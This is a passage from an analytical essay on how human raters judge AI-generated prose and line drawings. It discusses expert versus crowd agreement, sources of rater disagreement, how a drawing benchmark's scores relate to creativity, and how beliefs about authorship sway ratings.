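In a second round, the researchers *fine-tuned* a model (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Three writers and 21 general readers judged each of the resulting 90 pairs.

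The researchers measured agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, which compares how often two readers agree, $P_o$, with how often they would agree by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

If both passages are equally popular, two readers agree half the time by chance. A kappa of 0.58 then means they agree 79% of the time, and a kappa of 0.08 means they agree 54% of the time.

| Question | AI method | Writers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Kappa, writers | Kappa, general readers |
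|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Prompt only | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Style | Prompt only | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Quality | Fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style | Fine-tuned | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

(The "prompt only" percentages are calculated from the published odds ratios.)

When the models had only a prompt to work from, the writers preferred the human passages and the general readers preferred the AI ones. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, the general readers by a wider margin.

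Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the writers' initial preference for human prose as six- to eight-fold, which overstates it. Their odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. When writers must choose one of two passages, these odds are inverses, so dividing them squares the actual ratio. On quality, the writers chose the human passage 73% of the time, or slightly less than three to one.

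The general readers' average is still useful despite their low agreement. If we treat kappa as the reliability of one reader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.62 for the average quality rating of 19 general readers and 0.68 for that of three writers. The two panels reached opposite conclusions even though their averages were almost equally reliable.

The writers were also responding to measurable features of the text. A program for detecting AI writing flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted pairs, the higher the program scored a passage's likelihood of being AI-written, the less often the writers chose it. General readers' choices were much less closely related to this score. Clichés explained about 16% of the link between the score and the writers' choices. But we can't tell whether the writers disliked the clichés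 themselves or recognized AI writing and marked it down, which they had a professional reason to do.

### The reasons the two groups gave

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports majority votes instead of individual choices. On quality, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the AI had only a prompt, and the AI passage in 62.2% after fine-tuning. The paper has the same 28 writers, the same numbers of pairs and matching kappas, so the judgements are probably the same ones behind the earlier figures, and these results are not independent support for them. Majority voting makes a preference look stronger, so 73% of the individual choices can become 83% of the pairs.

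The new part is a smaller crowd of 131 people, with five judging each pair. They preferred the passages from fine-tuned models, by 69% to 31% on quality and 80% to 20% on style. When the models were only prompted, the crowd chose the AI passage in 56% of pairs for quality and 47% for style. With 150 pairs, neither figure is clearly different from an even split, so the results are less clear than the abstract's statement that the crowd consistently preferred AI writing.

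Both groups had to explain their choices. General readers often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. Writers gave longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often discussed the narrator's point of view or quoted particular lines. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace is famous for very long sentences. The complaint is a reasonable opinion about quality, but someone who doesn't know how Wallace writes lacks information needed to judge the style.

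The judges' explanations also suggest a shared taste. Two writers who judged the same imitation of Annie Ernaux both criticized one passage for explaining too much. "Show, don't tell" was a slogan of American writing programs as early as the 1940s, and nearly all of these judges were studying or had studied in such programs. They may have agreed because over-explaining is bad writing, or because their teachers disliked it. A panel of novelists who had never taken a writing course would help show which explanation is right.

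Some of the writers lost confidence in their standards after learning that they had preferred AI passages. One admitted to looking "primarily for just readability". Kaufman and Baer give a student on a graduate art course as an example of a quasi-expert, so many of the 28 writers were quasi-experts by their definition. That label is debatable, because several of the writers had already published in respected magazines or signed book contracts.

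### Expert ratings of drawings

There is much less evidence on drawings. Nath and colleagues had two experts rate 1,338 drawings by children, adults and DALL-E 2, but did not collect crowd ratings. They do not explain what qualified the two as experts. The average of the two experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.82, which implies about 0.69 for one expert, compared with 0.25 for one PainterBench worker. Some of that difference must come from the range of drawings, from four-year-olds' to adults', and from the scoring protocol the experts followed.

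The experts' scores depended heavily on whether a drawing was easy to interpret, which could matter for PainterBench. Mistral Large 3, for example, beat the human sample on creativity by 0.55 to 0.41 but scored only 0.30 on recognizability, against 0.53 for the human drawings. A panel that valued clarity as much as these two experts did might have ranked it below the human sample. GPT-6 Astra beat the human sample on both measures and would probably have kept its lead.

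In *DrawAI*, Cao, Kong and colleagues (2026) report good agreement among five experts, but on a very different task. In their benchmark, DrawAI-Bench, a model has to rebuild a picture of something like a slide or a diagram as an editable file. The experts, who had at least two years' experience of editing such material, completed a tutorial and 20 practice examples, then answered specific questions about the results with "yes", "partial" or "no". Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.66 for tables to 0.78 for formulas and shapes. The experts had the original picture as a target and had practised together on the same standard, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well illustrators would agree on creativity.

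Direct comparisons of experts and non-experts on visual work are small. Besides the 22 collages, Kaufman and Baer describe another of Amabile's studies of children's art, in which the ratings of experts and a mixed group of non-experts correlated at 0.69. With training, as in the study that Hennessey and colleagues describe, non-experts can come much closer to experts. Kaufman and Baer report that when five artists and five trained non-experts rated 20 drawings, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for creativity, but this doesn't show how close the non-experts would have come without training.

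Indirect evidence also suggests that crowds can recognize artistic ability. In the study by Rondini and colleagues, online raters ranked visual artists first without knowing who had made the drawings. But their ratings on all five criteria, including originality and aesthetics, were so strongly correlated that a single component explained 85% of the variance. The artists may have scored well because their drawings were more attractive, not because their ideas were better.

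No published study seems to have had both experts and a crowd rate the same AI drawings for creativity. It would not be hard to run one, because Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender have released the drawings from their study. Ten illustrators could each rate ten drawings by each of the 14 models, for a total of 1,400 ratings. If the illustrators ranked the models as the crowd workers did, the choice of judges would matter much less for PainterBench's main conclusions.

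### What a combined score hides

Averaging the two groups' ratings into one score can make the winner depend on how the groups are weighted, and the score may not describe either group's opinion. In the prose study, the AI received 27% of the writers' choices and 57% of the general readers' choices on the quality of the prompted passages. If each group counts equally, the AI gets 42% and the human passages win. If each choice counts equally, the AI gets 53% and wins, because there were 19 general readers for every three writers.

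The combined score would also hide most of the effect of fine-tuning on the writers' choices. They chose the AI 27% of the time before fine-tuning and 58% after, which reversed their preference. With all the choices pooled, the AI's share rises only from 53% to about 69%, which would look like growth in a small existing preference for AI.

Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly analyse the groups separately but pool them when comparing the 30 authors. They report that readers preferred the fine-tuned model's prose to the human imitations for 28 of the 30. Seven in eight of the pooled judgements came from general readers, so the result mainly reflects their taste.

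The same thing would happen if PainterBench added two illustrators to its twelve workers and averaged all 14 ratings. If both illustrators gave a drawing a 2 and every worker gave it a 4, the average would be 3.7, which barely reflects the illustrators' opinion. Reporting the 2 and the 4 separately requires no extra ratings and lets readers decide whose opinion they need.

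## Whether disagreement is error or information

Writers and general readers can disagree about a piece of prose, but people within a single panel disagree too. In PainterBench, one worker's creativity rating has a reliability of about 0.25, so about three-quarters of the variance in single ratings comes from something other than the workers' shared view of how the drawings differ. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender call what remains after averaging "residual rating noise". Some of it is surely noise, but some may be people's considered opinions.

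*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes "noise", which is disagreement caused by mistakes and unclear instructions, from "signal", which is disagreement that arises because people must draw on their own beliefs and experience to answer.

### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose one worker gives a drawing of a snail a 2 and another gives it a 4. The gap could have at least four causes:

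| Source | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The first worker was tired or misclicked | The same person gives a different rating when asked again |
| Severity | The first worker rates everything lower | A rater model finds a similar gap on other drawings |
| A different reading of the question | One worker judges the idea, the other the skill | The workers' explanations, or new ratings after rewording the question |
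| Taste or values | Both judge the idea, but only one enjoys visual jokes | Each person's rating stays the same, their explanations show the same reading, and people with similar tastes agree |

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate such causes in a statistical model of how people label data. A simplified version for drawings is

$$y_{njt} = \mu_n - \alpha_j + \delta_{nj} + \varepsilon_{njt}.$$

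Here $\mu_n$ is the average opinion of drawing $n$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, $\delta_{nj}$ is that rater's lasting view of the drawing, and $\varepsilon_{njt}$ is the rater's error on occasion $t$. If each person rates a drawing only once, as in PainterBench, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ always appear together and no calculation can separate them.

Asking people again would help. Suppose PainterBench's workers rated the same drawings a month later, and each person's two sets of standardized ratings correlated at 0.60. Shared differences between drawings would then account for 25% of the variance, lasting personal views for 35% and slips for 40%. If the correlation were only 0.25, all of the disagreement would be slips. (People who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are.)

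Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither, and explained each choice. Two months later, the annotators judged everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. The published regressions imply that a typical annotator departed from the consensus about 18% of the time but later rejected only about 7% of their own labels. Much of the disagreement therefore doesn't seem to come from slips. But with only four annotators, the interval for the 7% runs from 2% to 21%, and accepting an old explanation is easier than choosing the same label again from scratch.

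Even when raters hold stable opinions, they may disagree because they read the question differently. Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*, had nine people rate AI-generated images from 1 to 4 for use on a T-shirt, in a presentation or as a phone background. A picture of a hedgehog got 4, 3 and 3 as a T-shirt graphic but 1, 3 and 2 as a phone background. People who are asked only how good an image is may each imagine a different use.

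The hedgehog image alone is weak evidence, because different people rated it for each purpose. Across all the images, average ratings for T-shirts and phone backgrounds agreed less (0.29 on a version of Krippendorff's alpha) than those for T-shirts and presentations (0.46), so the purpose seems to matter in some cases and hardly at all in others.

A rater's general habits can also look like disagreement about particular items. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) separates how readily people assign several emotions to a text from where they draw the line between two similar emotions. One annotator marked a core emotion in only 184 of 1,677 texts. Someone who marks so few will seem to disagree with the other annotators, even when they interpret the texts the same way.

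### The case for averaging

We can define a drawing's true creativity score as the average rating that everyone in some population would give it. Twelve ratings are then a sample of opinion, and their mean estimates the true score without bias, whether people differ because of slips or because of taste. In this sense, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender are right that the noise does not bias the models' averages. The simplest argument for averaging instead assumes that every drawing has a true score independent of opinion, just as a tumour is either present or absent, and that raters perceive it imperfectly, but few people would accept this about creativity.

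This argument holds only if the raters resemble the population that the claim is about and all answer the same question. The step from 1 to 2 on the rating scale must also represent as large a difference as the step from 4 to 5, and the reader must want to know the average opinion rather than which people like which outputs.

Average ratings can be very stable even if raters don't share one standard. *PixelBench* (2026), a benchmark for pixel art, had ten people rank twelve artworks for each task. Leaderboards from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.98. This is good evidence that a similar panel would rank the models in much the same way, but it doesn't show that the raters agreed on what makes good pixel art. If they had belonged to two camps with opposite tastes, each random half would usually have contained some of both, and the leaderboards could still have matched.

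Averaging ratings can be harder to defend when items have a correct answer that can't be observed directly. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) studies how to score a classification program, such as one that identifies offensive comments, when human raters disagree. If there is an objective truth and every mistake does equal harm, no fixed number of raters guarantees the score the program would get against the correct answers. The paper reports cases in which a single rater's labels rank two programs correctly but a majority vote of three raters reverses the order. A majority vote reduces random errors, but it makes the wrong answer more likely on an item that most people get wrong.

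For subjective tasks, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the program against each rater separately and then averaging the scores. Missing a comment that 90% of people find offensive then lowers the score more than missing one that 60% find offensive, whereas the two misses count equally if the program is scored against the majority vote. A drawing's mean rating already counts each rater separately.

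### The case for keeping the disagreement

If "creative" means what people find creative, then disagreement about a drawing is part of how creative it is, and averaging the ratings removes that information. It also hides any minority that consistently sees something the others miss. This argument is convincing only if the disagreement has some structure, because raters who click at random also disagree with others. The best evidence of structure comes from judgements about harm, not art.

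Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people decide whether each of 3,000 social media comments about immigration was racist. The strictest labelled 1,575 comments racist and the most lenient 379, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39. A rater model that estimated the number of groups from the data divided the annotators into groups of six and four, and gave every comment a separate score for each group. Both groups contained people who labelled many comments racist and people who labelled few, so the groups differed in *which* comments they found racist.

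The two sets of scores correlated at 0.60, and the groups differed most over politically charged comments. The annotators had similar social backgrounds, so a researcher who compared only demographic groups might have missed the split. However, the model assigns each annotator to exactly one group, and ten annotators are too few to show that the same two groups exist elsewhere.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a dataset from the largest study of this kind for images. The researchers recruited 637 people from 30 groups of about equal size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Participants saw 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts and rated how harmful they found them on a five-point scale. Agreement was low, at 0.24, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen images on which earlier raters disagreed.

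Demographic groups differed in their ratings, but only slightly. The probability that a randomly chosen woman would find an image more harmful than a randomly chosen man would was 0.55, where 0.50 means no difference. The figure was 0.57 when comparing Black and White raters and 0.503 when comparing the youngest and oldest groups. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, 0.55 would mean that gender explains less than 1% of their variance. Most disagreement was therefore between people of the same gender, age group or ethnicity.

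Small differences can still change decisions about particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated five-person safety panels and looked for images that one group would usually flag and everyone else would usually pass. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias or stereotyping, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that everyone else passed. Some of these may be due to chance. Each image had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so repeatedly drawing five of them can't show whether other members of the group would agree. It would be useful to compare these counts with the number flagged by six people picked regardless of ethnicity.

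The diverse raters also saw many bias problems that raters trained in safety policy had passed. The researchers did not know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether training or background explained the difference.

Nobody has shown that groups like these differ over the creativity of line drawings. PainterBench's rater pool was balanced by gender, which gives men's and women's tastes equal weight but doesn't show whether they differ.

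### Six ones and six fives

Suppose six of PainterBench's workers give a drawing a 1 and the other six give it a 5. If we treat all disagreement as error, we estimate the drawing's score as 3 and conclude that every worker was off by two points. The 95% interval for the mean would be roughly 1.7 to 4.3, and the natural way to narrow it would be to collect more ratings.

But ordinary error would rarely produce this pattern. People who are unsure about a middling drawing mostly choose 2, 3 or 4. Even if twelve workers clicked at random, they would all avoid those ratings on only about one drawing in 60,000. The split almost certainly means something, though we can't tell what from the ratings alone. Perhaps half of the workers saw a visual joke and the other half saw a scribble, or perhaps they all saw the joke and only half found it original.

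The mean of 3 estimates the average rating that another large group of similar workers would give, and it is the right value to use for the drawing when calculating the model's overall average. It is a poor predictor of any one person's reaction, since a guess of 3 would have been wrong by two points for all twelve people. An illustrator deciding whether to publish the drawing would want to know that half the audience may love it.

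Drawings rated one by six people and five by six others cannot be typical of PainterBench. Those ratings have a standard deviation of 2.1, whereas the published figures imply that the ratings of a single drawing usually have a standard deviation of about 1.1. For most drawings, the mean is probably a fair description of what people thought, and anyone can look for the exceptions in the published ratings.

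### When one person could defend several answers

One person can have more than one answer in mind, although we have assumed otherwise so far. A worker might think that a drawing deserves a 2 as a picture of a snail and a 4 as a joke about housing. Unlike a difference in taste, this can happen with only one rater. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where more than one rating of the same response is correct or reasonable, depending on how the rater interprets the instructions. The cause may be that the response lacks context or that the instructions leave a word like "creative" partly undefined.

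Most studies use *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick one answer. The alternative is to let the rater mark every answer they find defensible, which Guerdan and colleagues call a *response set*. Suppose people have to say whether a drawing is creative, and those who could defend both answers choose between them at random:

| | Only "yes" is defensible | Only "no" is defensible | Both are | "Yes" under forced choice | "Yes" in response set |
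|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing 1 | 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% | 55% |
| Drawing 2 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% | 70% |

Forced choice gives both drawings the same result, although nearly a third of people are torn about the second and nobody is torn about the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets cannot be recovered from forced choices unless the instructions specify what to do when several answers seem right. One way to do this is to add a "maybe" option and tell people to use it in exactly those cases.

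This can lead researchers to choose the wrong AI model as a substitute for human raters. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight language models, now old, on 11 rating tasks. In the toxic-comment task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's forced choices best and Mistral Small came seventh. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. (In the published version, which covers nine models, the largest loss is 31%.) The rankings differ because people and models choose differently when more than one answer seems reasonable.

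In these experiments, the researchers assumed various values for how often someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic"; no people marked response sets. Mistral Small came first when that share was at least 30%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet really was the best when it was zero. The experiments therefore show how badly forced choice can mislead, but not how often it does.

Response sets, in which raters mark every rating they could defend, take more effort than single ratings, but a study may not need many. In the simulations, collecting both for 100 items corrected the choice of model almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. PainterBench's researchers could ask some workers for response sets on 100 of the drawings.

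### Consistency within a rater

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, argue that raters do not need to give identical ratings. In their study, 11,143 online workers answered ten questions about social media comments, and a many-facet Rasch model estimated each worker's severity. A strict worker and a lenient one should answer differently about the same comment, but each needs to apply their own standard consistently, so that a single severity value describes them well. Kennedy and colleagues add that raters may agree because they share a bias.

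Raters A and B in the five-drawing table have zero percent agreement, but B's rating was always exactly one point below A's, so we can work out either person's ratings from the other's.

The argument works well for severity but not for taste. A rater who always dislikes snails is consistent, but the Rasch model would still count their low ratings for snails as error.

### What to report

*Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns against treating low agreement as proof of bad data. It recommends reporting an agreement coefficient together with the spread of the ratings and any differences between groups of raters. A benchmark can report each model's mean rating, the whole distribution of ratings, or separate scores for groups of raters, and the choice affects how the models rank.

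Means always produce a complete ranking, but they can put a model that divides people next to one that everybody finds average. Distributions show the difference, but they may not settle which model is better. Take three invented models:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0% | 5% | 45% | 40% | 10% | 3.55 |
| Divisive | 45% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 50% | 3.10 |
| Steady | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3.00 |

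Strong beats Steady however much we value each step up the scale, because at every level from 2 to 5, at least as many of Strong's ratings as Steady's reach that level. Divisive ranks first if only a 5 counts as success and last if a 3 or higher does. Its mean puts it second only because we chose to treat all steps on the scale as equal. Raw distributions also include differences in how strict raters are, so a mixture of strict and lenient raters can make a model look more divisive than it is.

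Scoring each group of raters separately shows whose opinion a ranking reflects, but it can produce several rankings, each based on fewer ratings. If PainterBench's twelve workers per drawing came from two groups of six, each group's score for a drawing would have a reliability of about 0.67, compared with 0.80 for the full panel, assuming that people within a group agree no better than the panel as a whole. Using twelve raters from each of DIVE's 30 groups would raise the cost of rating the 2,100 drawings from about $630 to about $19,000 at PainterBench's rates.

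Ranking the models separately for each group of raters would be much cheaper than scoring every drawing separately for each group. Collecting one rating per drawing from each of the 30 groups would cost about $1,600. Each model would then have 150 creativity ratings per group, for a standard error of roughly 0.1 on the five-point scale. That would be enough to distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol (3.45) from GPT-5.6 Luna (3.12) in most groups, if the group shared the overall opinion of them. But with 30 rankings of 14 models, some would differ by chance, so researchers should decide which groups to compare before they see the ratings.

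## What the scores can be taken to measure

However a benchmark reports disagreement, its numbers describe ratings. GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.95 for creativity and GPT-5.6 Luna 3.12. Most readers will take this to mean that GPT-6 Astra draws more creatively, which is a claim about the models. Getting from the ratings to the claim takes four premises:

1. The raters answered the question that the researchers put to them.
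2. That question captures what we mean by drawing creatively.
3. The starting shapes represent the kinds of drawing that the claim covers.
4. Nothing except the models' creative ability moved the scores.

If one of these assumptions is false, the claim may still be true, but the ratings don't establish it. A narrower claim about what online workers thought of these particular drawings requires far fewer assumptions.

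### Random and systematic error

Random error, such as a misclick or a worker's passing mood, is as likely to help one model as another. It makes a ranking less precise, but more data reduce its effect. Systematic error favours some models over others, so it shifts the ranking, and more data make us more confident in the wrong order without correcting it.

Suppose model A's drawings deserve an average score 0.10 points higher than model B's, and random error gives the measured difference a standard error of 0.10. Suppose also that raters like something irrelevant about B's style, which adds 0.15 points to B's average.

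| | Expected lead of A | Chance that B comes out ahead | The same, with ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | +0.10 | 16% | Under 0.1% |
| Random error and a bias towards B | −0.05 | 69% | 94% |

Reliability coefficients do not detect this kind of bias, because they count a preference that all the raters share as a real difference between drawings.

A bias that helps every model equally does not change their ranking, but it can still distort a comparison with people. If raters give extra credit for neat lines, and all the models draw equally neat lines that are neater than people's, the models will stay in the same order but the human sample will look worse than it should.

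### Whether raters judged the idea

PainterBench's workers were instructed to rate how creative the idea was and to ignore how skilfully the model had drawn it. A rater can only do this if the idea is visible. Patterson and colleagues showed their student raters a label for each drawing because the drawings were often abstract and hard to make out. PainterBench's workers saw no titles and often couldn't tell what they were looking at. Luna's drawings averaged only 2.21 out of 5 for recognizability, yet Luna ranked fifth of the 14 models for creativity. Many workers must have rated an idea they read into the drawing, or just the drawing's general look.

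Showing raters the titles would cause new problems. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender found that the models' titles averaged 6.1 words and the human titles 2.3. The models wrote titles like "Cosmic Clockwork Fish", while people wrote "a house". Raters might give credit for the wording, and they could easily learn to recognize which drawings came from a model. A short label written by someone else, such as "fish", would avoid both problems and still tell raters what the drawing showed.

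Raters may also have been responding to the amount of ink in a drawing rather than to its idea. Patterson and colleagues counted the inked pixels in each drawing because more elaborate responses tend to get higher ratings on many creativity tests. Across their sets of drawings, ink correlated with the human ratings at between 0.33 and 0.55. The correlations in PainterBench are similar, at 0.40 for the models' drawings and 0.37 for the human ones. The same workers' ratings of recognizability barely correlated with ink (0.10 and 0.13).

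These correlations don't prove that workers ignored the instruction, because better ideas may take more ink, just as they may take more drawing operations. In PainterBench's published averages, ink and creativity correlate at about 0.59 across the 14 models, and at 0.83 without Claude Opus 5. Either a bias towards ink or real differences in ability could therefore produce much of the ranking.

The amount of ink doesn't fully explain the scores. Four models used more ink than GPT-6 Astra but scored lower. Claude Opus 5 used by far the most, and among its drawings, ink correlated with creativity at −0.21 and with recognizability at −0.48. In one trial, it finished drawing a nesting bird early, then added rain for about 120 more rounds until the rain crowded the bird.

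An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could make a sparse and a dense version of the same 100 drawings and show each worker only one version. If the dense versions got higher creativity ratings, raters would be rewarding the ink itself. Researchers could also test whether the instruction affects the ratings by telling half of the workers to rate the idea and the other half to rate the drawing as a whole. Background information can affect raters. For example, undergraduates gave collages higher creativity ratings when they had the artists' ages.

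### Whether the question captures creativity

PainterBench describes its construct in three ways. The researchers set out to measure "figural divergent thinking", which they define as the ability to develop a shape fragment into an original drawing. They asked each model for the most *original* drawing it could think of, and asked the workers how *creative* each drawing was.

Psychologists usually define something as creative if it is both original and effective. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender interpret the models' higher creativity ratings as greater originality, and their lower recognizability as a lack of effectiveness. But nobody rated originality. The creativity ratings also correlate with recognizability at 0.61, so they probably reflect a mixture of originality and effectiveness, although a halo effect may account for part of the correlation. And a drawing can be effective without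 being recognizable, as in abstract art.

If creativity does require a drawing that people can make out, the comparison with the human sample looks very different. The table uses the original five-point scale:

| | Creativity | Recognizability | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 2.96 | 2.81 | 2.88 |
| Human sample | 2.39 | 3.21 | 2.80 |

The models' lead shrinks from 0.57 to 0.08. Only seven of the 14 models beat the human sample on the combined score, one of them barely, compared with 11 on creativity alone. Equal weights are arbitrary, but we cannot work out the right weights from the ratings, because the choice depends on what we mean by "creative".

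Psychologists often test whether a measure captures its construct by comparing it with other measures. *Convergent validity* means the scores correlate strongly with other measures of the same construct. *Discriminant validity* means they correlate less with measures of different constructs. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and applied both ideas to the benchmarks.

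Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because a "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark often ranked the models as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. One widely used test of social bias, scored by accuracy, ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format gave more similar rankings than benchmarks on the same subject.

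Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that need human raters, so their results are not direct evidence about drawing, but the same checks would work for PainterBench. If another drawing test with different raters put the 14 models in a similar order, that would be evidence of convergent validity. Desai and colleagues point out, however, that two benchmarks may disagree because they define a concept in different but reasonable ways. If PainterBench's order closely matched the models' order on mathematics problems, it would be hard to argue that it measures creativity in particular.

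Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks and found that 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 35% compared it with similar benchmarks, and 32% compared the models with people. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). PainterBench does better than most by these standards because it defines what it measures, reports confidence intervals and includes a human sample.

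### From thirty shapes to drawing in general

*Content validity* is how well the items cover the domain the claim is about. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, illustrate poor coverage with a poetry benchmark that never asks for a haiku. They built a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for test items on a given subject, and used it to check whether different items on one subject rank models alike. Models that ranked first on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank nearly last on passage-completion questions on the same religion.

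PainterBench's shapes came from a program that followed Barbot's design principles for incomplete-drawing tasks, and they probably represent such tasks well. The phrase "draws more creatively" covers far more than these tasks. An illustrator chooses colours, varies line thickness, shades, and works to a client's brief, none of which a PainterBench model can do. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender say that they have not tested colour or freehand strokes. A model that places circles and straight lines well might be much less impressive with a brush.

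Luna did about equally well with and without a starting shape, which is some reason to think the results extend to other simple line drawings, at least for that model. Extending them to illustration would require a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison of PainterBench scores with art directors' ratings of the same models' finished illustrations.

Narrow or haphazard coverage is common. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of benchmarks took all their items from whatever data were easily available, and another 27% took some of them that way. Only 17% chose any items at random from a defined set of possible tasks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Random sampling from a narrow domain would not make the coverage broader, because adding more line fragments, for example, would only tell us more about performance on line fragments.

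### Instructions and tools

A model's scores can change with the wording of the task. PainterBench's standard instruction asks only for originality. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender ran a side experiment with Luna in which they added a request that someone who did not know the title be able to say what the drawing showed. A third version also included an example of someone turning a circle into a clock face.

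| Instruction to Luna | Recognizability | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35 | |
| Ask for something a viewer could identify | 0.52 | +0.10 to +0.23 |
| The same, with an example | 0.45 | +0.02 to +0.17 |

The human sample scored 0.53, so the added request nearly closed the gap. When the researchers told Luna which object to draw, its recognizability was 0.51. Luna's low score in the main study therefore doesn't show that it can't draw recognizable things. It mostly shows what Luna does when nobody asks for them. (The example may seem to have backfired, but each version produced only 30 drawings, so the difference between 0.52 and 0.45 could easily be chance.)

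The paper does not give creativity scores for Luna's drawings here, so we don't know whether making them clearer also made them less original. The answer could greatly affect the ranking. If a change of wording raised Luna's creativity score by 0.17 and the other models' scores stayed the same, Luna would move from fifth place to second, while a drop of 0.17 would move it to tenth.

The tools a model is given also affect its score. Luna's creativity score rose by 0.07 (95% interval, 0.04 to 0.10) with SVG code, which would put it level with GPT-5.6 Sol in third place, and fell by 0.08 when it was restricted to dots. The intervals for both effects exclude zero, so they don't support Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender's conclusion that the level of creativity does not depend on the interface or the set of tools. The effects are small compared with the range of 0.46 between the best and worst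 models, but larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models. Since only Luna was tested, we can't tell whether SVG would help every model equally, which would leave the ranking unchanged, or mainly those that had seen a lot of SVG in training.

The researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar tools because they wanted to know whether a model can still be creative when it has to act through tools over many turns. Skill with the tools belongs in a score meant to answer that question, but it is a source of error if the score is used to support the broader claim that one model has more creative ideas than another.

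Qwen3.5-9B is the clearest case. The drawing program rejected 606 of its operations because of formatting errors. In one trial it rejected every operation, so the canvas never changed, and the model titled the result "Fish Shimmering with Geometric Movement". The workers saw only the starting shape, so their ratings were fair to the picture but did not measure the quality of the model's idea. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately and letting models try again after a formatting error. PainterBench did report the errors to Qwen3.5-9B, but the model continued without correcting them.

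### What raters believe about the artist

PainterBench's instructions to workers mentioned "the artist" but not AI, because earlier studies had found that people may rate art lower when they think a machine made it. This prevents an AI label from affecting the ratings, but workers could still guess that a machine made the art.

People's guesses about whether a picture is human-made are closely linked to what they like. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses a 2024 online test in which blog readers judged whether a person had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and then named their favourite. The 9,152 people analysed judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people said the same of those pictures 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, the difference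 was 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same whether the favourite was human-made or AI-generated.

The test can't show whether people enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or conclude that a person made it because they enjoy it. Participants named their favourites last, so some may have chosen from the pictures they had already called human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems and judged each poem's authorship only after rating it. People were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human had written a poem for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point quality scale. Naming a favourite last can't explain that result, although readers could still have suspected who or what had written a poem while reading it.

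An experiment with false labels shows that beliefs about authorship can change judgements. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in many styles. They had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people compared the two versions and chose the one that better matched the style. Each participant saw no labels, true labels or swapped labels, assigned at random.

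| Labels | Share of choices for the AI version |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| True | 47.8% |
| Swapped, so that the AI text appeared under Queneau's name | 61.5% |

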